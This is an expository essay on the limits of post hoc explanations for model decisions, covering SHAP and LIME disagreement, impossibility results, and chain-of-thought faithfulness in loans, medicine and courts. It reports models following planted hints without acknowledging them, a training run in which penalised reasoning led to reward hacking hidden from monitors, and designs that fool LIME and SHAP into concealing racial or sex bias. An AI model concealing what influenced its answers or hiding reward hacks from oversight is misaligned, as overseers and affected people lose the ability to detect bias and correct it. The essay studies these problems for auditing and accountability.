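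Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, they looked at the eleven words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of these words the same rank. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, the methods often named similar inputs in their top five, but this is weak evidence of agreement because there are only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. When they compared the order of all seven inputs, the rankings from 10 of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for some defendants.

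The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches of the photograph, shared 95% of their top-scoring patches. Two of the gradient methods, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

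Some of this disagreement involves no error. In the two-factor loan example, LIME gave each factor 30 points and SHAP gave each 25 because they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to inputs that interact or vary together, and offers a way to find groups of cases in which the methods agree. But agreement does not show that an explanation is true, because a developer can train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes.

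Even with a single method, the explanation depends on which model the bank trained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed in at least one of their three most important inputs, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. Sometimes sex was among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a tree ensemble. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag one model and clear the other, although both had reached the same decision about the person.

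*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some instability of this kind is unavoidable when inputs are closely correlated. If low income and missed payments nearly always occur together, one good model may rely mostly on income and an equally good one on payments. No ranking of inputs can then be faithful to each model, stay the same from one model to the next, and put every pair of inputs in order. Even if SHAP is correct about each model, the applicant's main "reason" can change when the bank retrains.

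### What an attribution cannot reveal

An applicant who receives a list of SHAP numbers will probably want to know what would happen if one of her inputs changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that the numbers may not help her predict this at all.

The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a reference group. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate effects, one from each input, each input gets the number it would have got on its own.

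The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value, as income can, and that the reference group includes people whose values lie further away. It further assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to them. It also does not apply to the bank's table of two yes/no factors.

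A model with one input shows why the result holds. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a default risk of 60%, when the average in the reference group is 35%. A complete method has to attribute the 25-point difference to her income. If she earned £32,000, one model that fits these figures might predict a risk of 50%, and another might predict 65%. Both could still average 35% if they scored other people differently. The method would give her the same explanation under both models.

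Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution number, the family contains a model with both. Now suppose someone who sees only the attributions must say whether raising an input would raise the score. Let *a* be their chance of being right, in the worst case, when the score would rise, and *b* their chance when it would not. The theorem states that

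a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin would score one half on each, which also adds up to 1. So without more knowledge of the model, the applicant cannot rely on SHAP to learn which way to change an input. She also cannot conclude from an attribution of zero that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule did not affect patients' survival. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which SHAP assigns zero to the only input relevant to the prediction.

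The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting the effect of raising or lowering an input and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

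Attributions work for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a fairly smooth model responds to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of catching a real effect. A bank could easily do this, but an applicant could not, because they can submit only one application.

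*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests scoring groups of inputs rather than each input separately. It proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple models if some inputs are correlated, and that group scores can avoid this problem.

### Models built to look harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how someone could deliberately design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model often look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built models that decided real cases by race or sex alone but treated the artificial copies neutrally.

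The table shows how often the explanation ranked a harmless input, instead of race or sex, as the most important. The last column shows how often the disguised model designed to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the openly biased one.

| Data | Basis of the biased decisions | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decision (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
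| Crime in US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME matched the openly biased model in every case, so they kept all of its bias. SHAP was harder to fool because its numbers have to add up to the score, which tends to spread them over several inputs. When Slack and colleagues used two harmless inputs as decoys, the success rates on the first two datasets fell to 67% and 71%. Changing LIME's kernel width or the size of SHAP's reference group did not stop the deception. Researchers have since worked on defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but an explanation that shows no bias is poor evidence that a model is fair if it comes from an unmodified tool.

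### Opposed interests

When a bank refuses a loan and the applicant may sue, the bank would like an explanation that she cannot use against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that it can usually get one honestly, without a trick like the one above, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision and the bank can choose among many defensible accounts.

Whoever produces an explanation can choose at least four things: the explanation method, the settings, the model itself and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference group. One of Bordt and colleagues' examples applies four methods to the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals put most weight on capital gains. The reference group can matter just as much, as it did in the loan example.

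Counterfactual explanations partly avoid the problem of fidelity, since anyone who can resubmit an application can check whether the suggested change flips the decision. But Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a set of German credit data. All of them may be true of the model, and the bank could still choose the one least likely to cause trouble. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that flipped the decision of a tree ensemble also flipped that of a logistic regression on the same data, so the choice of model gives the bank more room to choose its explanation.

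The argument depends on how far the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's. A lender also wants to keep customers and avoid bad publicity, and many refusals involve nothing it would want to hide. But it has most reason to choose its explanation carefully in the cases where an explanation matters most to the applicant, such as those involving discrimination.

### Fixing the method in advance

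A court or regulator could take these choices away from the bank by naming the method, the settings and the reference group before anyone applied. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is perhaps the strongest version of this idea. The bank first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model hidden from customers and prevents the bank from changing it later. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The customer's software can use the proof to confirm that the bank ran the agreed version of LIME on the committed model, without learning anything else about the model. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that determine LIME's altered copies, so the bank cannot select convenient ones.

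On small neural networks, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for standard LIME, and the customer needed about a tenth of a second to check it. Such proofs would stop a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from adjusting the settings after the event for an awkward applicant.

The bank would still choose the model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop a bank from training a model to make biased decisions and produce innocent-looking explanations. They suggest that a further proof covering the training could prevent this. Bordt and colleagues think that inspectors could in principle find deliberate tricks by reading the code. It is much harder to object to a bank that trained several equally accurate models by ordinary means and kept the one with the most convenient explanations.

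The regulator would also have to decide which method to require. Tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues can rule out some methods, but no test identifies the correct one among the rest. The regulator could choose one by convention, and applicants would then at least receive explanations produced by the same method. But if it chose SHAP, the impossibility theorem would still apply, so an applicant with a properly certified explanation might not know whether a higher income would help her.

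A regulator might instead leave the choice of method open and rely on outsiders to catch false explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg examined whether a group of customers could do this by pooling their decisions and explanations. The number of cases the group needs is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the region each explanation covers, because the group has to find other people inside that region. With many inputs, these regions can be tiny. In an artificial example with 20 inputs, a linear explanation for some cases must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region or cover less than one case in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with greater access to the model could catch false explanations.

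Bordt and colleagues reply that such an auditor would not need the bank's explanations. Someone who can submit any application can compare refusal rates for men and women, or change only the sex on a form and see whether the decision changes. The experiments in *XAudit* (2022) partly support the use of explanations, which greatly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor of an unwilling bank would face them.

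A legal system that requires post hoc explanations should probably also prescribe the method for computing them, because this prevents a bank from picking explanations case by case. But the explanation is still not good evidence that the bank treated the applicant fairly. A regulator with the power to impose a method could also demand direct tests of the decisions, and would learn more from them.

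### Uses that survive

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism of post hoc explanations to situations where the parties' interests conflict. They accept that these explanations are useful for debugging, scientific discovery and other settings where everyone involved wants the same thing.

A developer trying to fix a model has no reason to choose a flattering explanation and can check whatever it suggests. If a heat map suggests that the model is detecting disease from a watermark in the corner of an X-ray, the developer can cover that corner on a few hundred scans and run the model again. If the predictions don't change, the developer has lost only a little time. Disagreement between methods also does less harm, because each method can suggest something different to test.

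An outside examiner can use an explanation in a similar way if it counts against the party that supplied it. A bank has no motive to invent an explanation that names sex as a leading factor, so an examiner who receives one has good reason to investigate. The explanation still does not prove that the model uses sex. Bilodeau and colleagues note that some versions of SHAP can give a large number to an input the model does not use, for instance because it is correlated with one the model does use.

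A developer acting in good faith can still be misled by a bad explanation method. Before relying on an explanation, the developer can at least randomise the model's weights and recompute the explanation, which requires no new data or retraining.

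## Explanations written by language models, and study of their internals

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the bank gives the refused woman's file to a language model and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The model might write a paragraph recommending refusal because her income is low for her debts and she missed a payment in March. The paragraph is easier to read than a list of SHAP numbers, and a loan officer could have written it.

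A separate program computes a feature attribution by a fixed procedure, whereas a language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its recommendation, by predicting what text should come next. The reasons may match whatever produced the recommendation, but nothing in this process requires them to, and they can read just as well if they don't. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites research suggesting that training makes such explanations more plausible but somewhat reduces their fidelity, which specialists in language models usually call faithfulness.

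The timing of the reasons also matters. Each new token depends on the text before it, so reasons written after the recommendation cannot have contributed to it. Developers therefore train reasoning models to write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The working can influence the answer, but so can anything else in the file, including details the working never mentions.

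### Planting a hint

As with SHAP numbers, researchers have no record of the model's real reasons to compare with its chain of thought, so they add a possible cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recorded models' answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. The hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option. The fidelity rate is the share of influenced answers for which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

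Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already used this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so detail was not evidence of honesty. When Anthropic studied training in which models learned to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

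Young's newer results, from twelve models that anyone can download, are better but uneven. Across 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint, but larger models did not do consistently better.

| What the hint suggested | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
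|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints at the top most resemble what a bank's file might contain, such as an earlier refusal or a senior colleague's opinion. The models acknowledged these two hints least.

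DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly. The definition alone can change the result substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For one model, two of the methods differed by more than 30 points. A supplier's advertised fidelity rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

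These figures are for the chain of thought, which the person receiving the answer may never see. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its final answer. A keyword search misses paraphrases, but the pattern is too strong for that to explain it fully. If the bank sends the applicant only the final paragraph, she may not learn of an influence that the bank could find in its own logs.

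Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more reliable without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two logically opposed questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

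These tests can detect omissions from an explanation, but they can't show that it is complete. A model that passes the professor test may still omit the applicant's postcode. Some researchers think chains of thought are useful anyway, because they often reveal bad behaviour even if they don't exactly match the underlying calculation. This seems right for a company monitoring its own system, because the company benefits from every problem it catches. An applicant trying to prove discrimination is in a weaker position, because the text may reveal nothing in her case.

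### Medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three language models on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, with a hint that flatly stated that a certain option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. It is not surprising that the models followed such a direct hint, but it is worrying for a doctor that the explanations usually presented the answer as a conclusion from the patient's symptoms. The companies have since replaced these models, and the replacements may behave differently.

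Another kind of test removes something the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 medical questions and list the main clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. In one question about a newborn with several abnormalities, deleting the heart defect changed the answer but deleting the cleft palate did not. Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%).

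Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. The low scores could also arise because a model has more evidence than it needs. If a patient has four clear signs of pneumonia, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis with any three of them, but it would be wrong to say that none of the four was a reason. Easy cases tend to have this redundancy, and the scores were lowest on the easy questions. Bolla and colleagues accept that their test measures how sensitive the output is to a deletion and does not reveal the model's internal mechanism. The hint experiments are better evidence of low fidelity, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer.

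In the same study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8% on average. A doctor who asks a second model for confirmation may get the same diagnosis with largely different reasons.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers could try to improve written reasoning by rewarding good reasons and penalising bad ones. Google accidentally did something similar in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), when it penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts, also called reward hacks, are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

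Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

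Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Banks and regulators also have reason to be careful. If a bank found its model writing about applicants' nationalities, it might train the model to stop, and the model might then keep using nationality without writing about it. The bank would have to check the model's decisions to find out.

### Reading the network instead

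Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network do and how they combine to produce an output. If it succeeded completely, a researcher could compare the model's stated reasons with the calculation that produced the output, instead of inferring its cause from the model's behaviour.

An obvious part to start with is the neuron. A neuron in a language model takes in numbers from earlier in the network and computes a single number, its activation. It then adds

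activation × w

to the running total that later parts of the network read. Here w is a fixed list of numbers that training has given to that neuron. For example, a neuron might have a high activation when the text mentions debt, and its w might make words about repayment more likely to come next.

Until recently most specialists thought that single neurons were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. Researchers responded by training a second network to separate the concepts, and then studied that one. The second network only approximates the first, which is a difficulty LIME also has.

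In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. According to Cammarata, much of what looked like random mixing is a neuron expanding from one pattern to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

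Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They describe a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from the neuron's effect on the output, since it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

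These claims are recent, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations matter. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would be active with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix unrelated things. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, although some of the techniques probably do.

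Researchers also risk finding meaning that isn't there. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports that several methods for studying networks, including some that intervene on a network's parts, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The heat maps that changed little after randomisation had the same fault, and claims about neurons need similar checks.

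### Whether large models can still be called black boxes

The new work considerably weakens the claim that a large model's parts correspond to nothing a person would recognise, at least for the open models that researchers have examined. This claim may be what people mean when they say that nobody can understand a large model.

A model may also be called a black box because nobody can follow how its parts produced a particular output. The evidence on this has changed much less. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At the largest model's rate, a loan file of 1,000 tokens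 would involve about 286 million activations, too many for a loan officer to read even if each had a clear label.

This figure probably overstates how much an investigator would have to examine, because it covers everything the model needs to predict general text. A single recommendation may depend on far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work at the research organisation Transluce with showing that small circuits of neurons can match a model's behaviour. Researchers can also have software agents describe the neurons, as Goodfire does, but somebody then has to check the descriptions. For now, it is usually accurate to say that nobody has followed a particular decision from start to finish, but too strong to say that large models cannot be understood.

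### What a judge or a doctor could take from either

A judge could use a model's written reasons to find claims worth checking, such as a missed payment that the bank's records do not show. But the judge should not assume that those reasons describe what caused the model's decision. If they do not mention nationality, that is very weak evidence that nationality played no part. A better test is to change the nationality in the file and see whether the decision changes, though this may take several runs because a language model's answers can vary.

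Human judges also give incomplete reasons. *Judge AI* (2026) compared a GPT model with human judges on a case from an earlier experiment. Sympathy seemed to influence the human judges, but they avoided mentioning it. Precedent was mentioned in 99% of the GPT model's judgments and 61% of the human judges', although the human judges wrote less and had only an hour. The model's judgments look more legalistic, but counting references to precedent cannot establish that precedent decided the case.

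Even reasons with perfect fidelity can mislead an applicant about what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that when each of several reasons is enough to justify a refusal, correcting only the one in the letter does not change the decision. Under the stricter 15% threshold considered earlier, a letter that gave the woman's income as the reason would be true, but the bank would still refuse her after a pay rise.

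Studying the network's internals could in principle give a court evidence of what caused a recommendation, which the model's own explanation does not. For example, an expert might identify neurons that respond to nationality, switch them off, and report that the recommendation changed. The expert would need access to the model's weights, though, and the court would need to know how often such findings are wrong. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so. This suggests that the methods are already useful for deciding where to investigate, but far from sufficient as expert evidence about one woman's loan.

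A doctor has only minutes and cannot inspect a model's neurons. Developers could do so before release, for instance to look for signs that a diagnostic model relies on which hospital sent the scan. At the bedside, the written explanation is useful mainly as a list of things to verify. If it cites a potassium level of 6.1 from this morning, the doctor can check the chart, but even if the number is right, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model used it. Evaluating these systems raises the same problem. A reviewer who marks only the text would give full marks to reasoning that is complete and medically correct, even though, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, such reasoning may not have caused the model's answer.

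## The argument for justifying decisions instead of explaining models

Babic and colleagues argue that a difference between the reasons given for a model's output and the output's actual cause matters less than most people assume, as long as nobody presents the reasons as a description of how the model works. They think a patient or a loan applicant mainly needs good reasons for the decision, and that people can find and test such reasons without knowing how the model produced its output.

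### Two kinds of reason

The argument begins with a distinction from the philosophy of action between *motivating reasons*, which move an agent to act, and *normative reasons*, which count in favour of an act whether or not they move the agent. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish for an easy test explains what he did but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without the risk of passing infected blood to a patient.

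People who ask why a model produced an output usually want something like a motivating reason. LIME and SHAP only approximate the model, although they seem to offer such a reason. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, had already criticised explanation methods for promising more than they deliver. The methods do not reliably supply normative reasons either, because they search for a good approximation rather than for morally relevant considerations. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where they work. Their argument is about models of images, genetic data and health records, where they think nobody can access the motivating reasons.

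They add that an explanation might not help even if one were available. One of their examples, loosely based on a system from Stanford University, is a neural network that predicts when a patient will die. Knowing how the network reached its prediction would not help a doctor decide whether to tell the patient, who may not want to know.

### The appeal judge and the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues use the American federal courts to show that people already accept justification without explanation. An appeal judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks for legal errors serious enough to overturn the decision. The appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor believed a police officer's testimony partly out of sympathy for the police, but still reviews the reasons in the written opinion. More than one sound legal argument can support the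 same result, and even the trial judge may not know their real motives.

Babic and colleagues then consider an automated system that ranks patients for scarce kidneys. Tom, who is low in the queue, demands to know why. They argue that the hospital should answer him with moral reasoning. The hospital would compare how badly he and the other patients need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and how many good years of life it would bring. It might also hold that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences.

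In an extreme version of the case, fifty of the patients are Black, in their twenties and healthy, and the other fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The system ranks all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. This seems hard to justify, and we can see that without SHAP values. The hospital might reply that it drew lots, which is a fair procedure even if the result looks terrible. Babic and colleagues think a lottery could be right for scarce vaccines in an emergency but would ordinarily be wrong for kidneys. They leave open whether a justification should appeal to the procedure, the outcomes or both.

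Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and justifiable. Testing has to establish its reliability, as it does for medicines whose mechanism is unknown. A model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They would require a justification for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, but not for every automated share trade. For many decisions in between, they suggest that people could apply for one. Having to give reasons exposes an institution to criticism and can also show respect for the person who loses out.

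Górski reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science, which distinguishes the *context of discovery*, or how someone arrives at a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, or how they defend it. Nobody expects a judge to report their brain activity or passing thoughts during a hearing, but Górski thinks explanation tools often offer the equivalent. A court that relies on an expert witness is a better example for a bank to follow. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they cannot just write that the expert has decided the case. A bank that relies on a credit score should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. Górski reads European credit law as requiring this, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they comply with the rules on paper but do nothing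 for the customer.

The two papers disagree about who should write the justification. Babic and colleagues think people should, because machines should not choose between competing values, at least at present. Górski suggests that a language model could draft it from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with fixed rules to catch mistakes. That would cost little, but a system that can write a convincing defence of any refusal does little to hold the bank to account.

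### A penalty for red sports cars

Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, transparent system for ranking transplant patients that weighs the right factors properly but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system is not enough to trust it, since anyone who learned of the penalty would trust the system less. But the example also counts against doing without explanations, because people could have trusted this system for what looked like good reasons until somebody read the rules.

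Checking the results might not have revealed the penalty. Suppose 10,000 patients need kidneys, 50 of them drive red sports cars, and half of all patients would normally get a kidney within a year. The penalty would reduce transplants among those 50 from about 25 to 22 or 23. Chance alone often produces a bigger difference, so even an auditor who sorted the patients by car would probably miss the penalty.

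A defender of the argument can reply that the hospital has other ways to find the penalty. It can ask what each of the model's inputs is for, and nobody could justify recording the colour of a patient's car. An auditor can also change the car's colour in a patient's file and run the model again. These are good answers for a model with a few dozen named inputs. But a model that reads scans or doctors' notes has no list of named inputs to check, and an auditor can vary only the features that somebody already suspects. Even an unreliable explanation can help here by suggesting what to test.

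The comparison with appeals has a similar weakness. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that a bribe to the trial judge would matter on appeal, but they treat this as an extreme exception. In automated decisions, improper influences missing from the stated reasons may not be rare, because models pick up bias from their data without anyone intending it. Appeal judges can usually ignore a trial judge's motives partly because other rules deal with them, such as the rule that a judge with a personal interest in a case has to step aside.

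Some justifications also depend on how the decision was made. "We drew lots" justifies Tom's place only if the hospital did draw lots, and a random draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a clinic treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but probably not if the clinic's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. The clinic has to find out why the gap arose before it can say whether the policy is justified.

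People may need an explanation to find out whether a justification is true. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a related claim about science, that explainable AI can provide reasons that publicly justify an opaque system's output.

### When a sound policy misjudges one person

A hospital with an excellent policy for allocating kidneys could still rank Tom wrongly if a clerk typed his age as 72 instead of 27. If he complained, the hospital could truthfully reply that its policy saves the most years of life and that the model did well in tests, but this would not uncover the mistake. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a nurse asks why the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient and is told that it was good to leave it there because the best surgeon in the world decided to.

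The obvious remedy is to require the hospital to justify the individual decision as well as the policy. Under Górski's version of this requirement, the hospital would have to state the facts it relied on, and Tom would spot the wrong age at once. This doesn't require knowing how the model works internally.

Tom is harder to help if the facts are right but the criteria leave room for judgement. Suppose reasonable people applying the hospital's criteria could rank him anywhere from 40th to 70th, and there are 50 kidneys. Then the model's own weighting of the criteria decides whether he gets one. The hospital can say that this weighting works well overall, but it can say nothing more about Tom's case. A human committee would also struggle to defend such a close decision. Tom could at least ask its members why they decided as they did, although their answers might not be accurate.

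### Reasons that nobody acted on

The appeal judge reviews reasons that the trial judge has publicly taken responsibility for. Whatever the private motive, the trial judge will look inconsistent if the next similar case comes out differently. When a model ranks patients, someone at the hospital writes the reasons afterwards, and those reasons do not change how the model will rank the next group.

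Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish doing the right thing from responding fittingly to a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying does both. If they gave the same amount because most of the doctors have brown eyes, they would still do the right thing, but they would not be responding to anything that makes it right. Knoks and Slavkovik connect justification with fitting responses, so in their sense an output could be right without being justified. They discuss agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. They note that such an agent cannot really justify its decisions beyond the uninformative statement that it maximised the reward.

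Part of this disagreement is about what "justified" means. Babic and colleagues could accept that a model is never justified in the way a conscientious donor is, and say they meant only that people can justify acting on its output. A stronger reply is that the model does not have to adopt the reasons because the hospital does. The hospital chooses the system and is answerable if the results depart from its announced criteria. Babic and colleagues say that when an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy.

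This reply works only if the hospital commits to its reasons in advance. In the flu example, Babic and colleagues imagine that the clinic notices the racial gap and switches from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest. Each policy has some merit, and the final totals may be racially balanced, but they think the process may still be objectionable. At the very least, the clinic should be open about the switch and explain the reason for it. An institution that wrote its reasons only after seeing each batch of outputs could change its policy every week without anyone noticing.

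### A dilemma for machine learning

Robbins argues that whether a decision needs explaining depends on whether that particular decision could cause harm, so it is a mistake to demand explanations from everything that makes decisions. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks requiring AI in general to be explicable is as strange as requiring it of children in general. A bank's fraud detector, for example, does not have to explain why it blocked a card, because the customer can confirm the payment.

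Another of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that the software cannot do harm, because an operator without it would also have missed the cases it misses. He admits in a footnote that operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one. This tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, called automation bias, makes harmless uses harder to identify than the example suggests.

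Robbins argues that when a decision does need explaining, such as refusing a loan, an explanation is useful only if someone can judge whether the considerations in it are acceptable. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. If they do not know, they cannot use the explanation to accept or reject the decision. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not be used to make decisions that require explanations.

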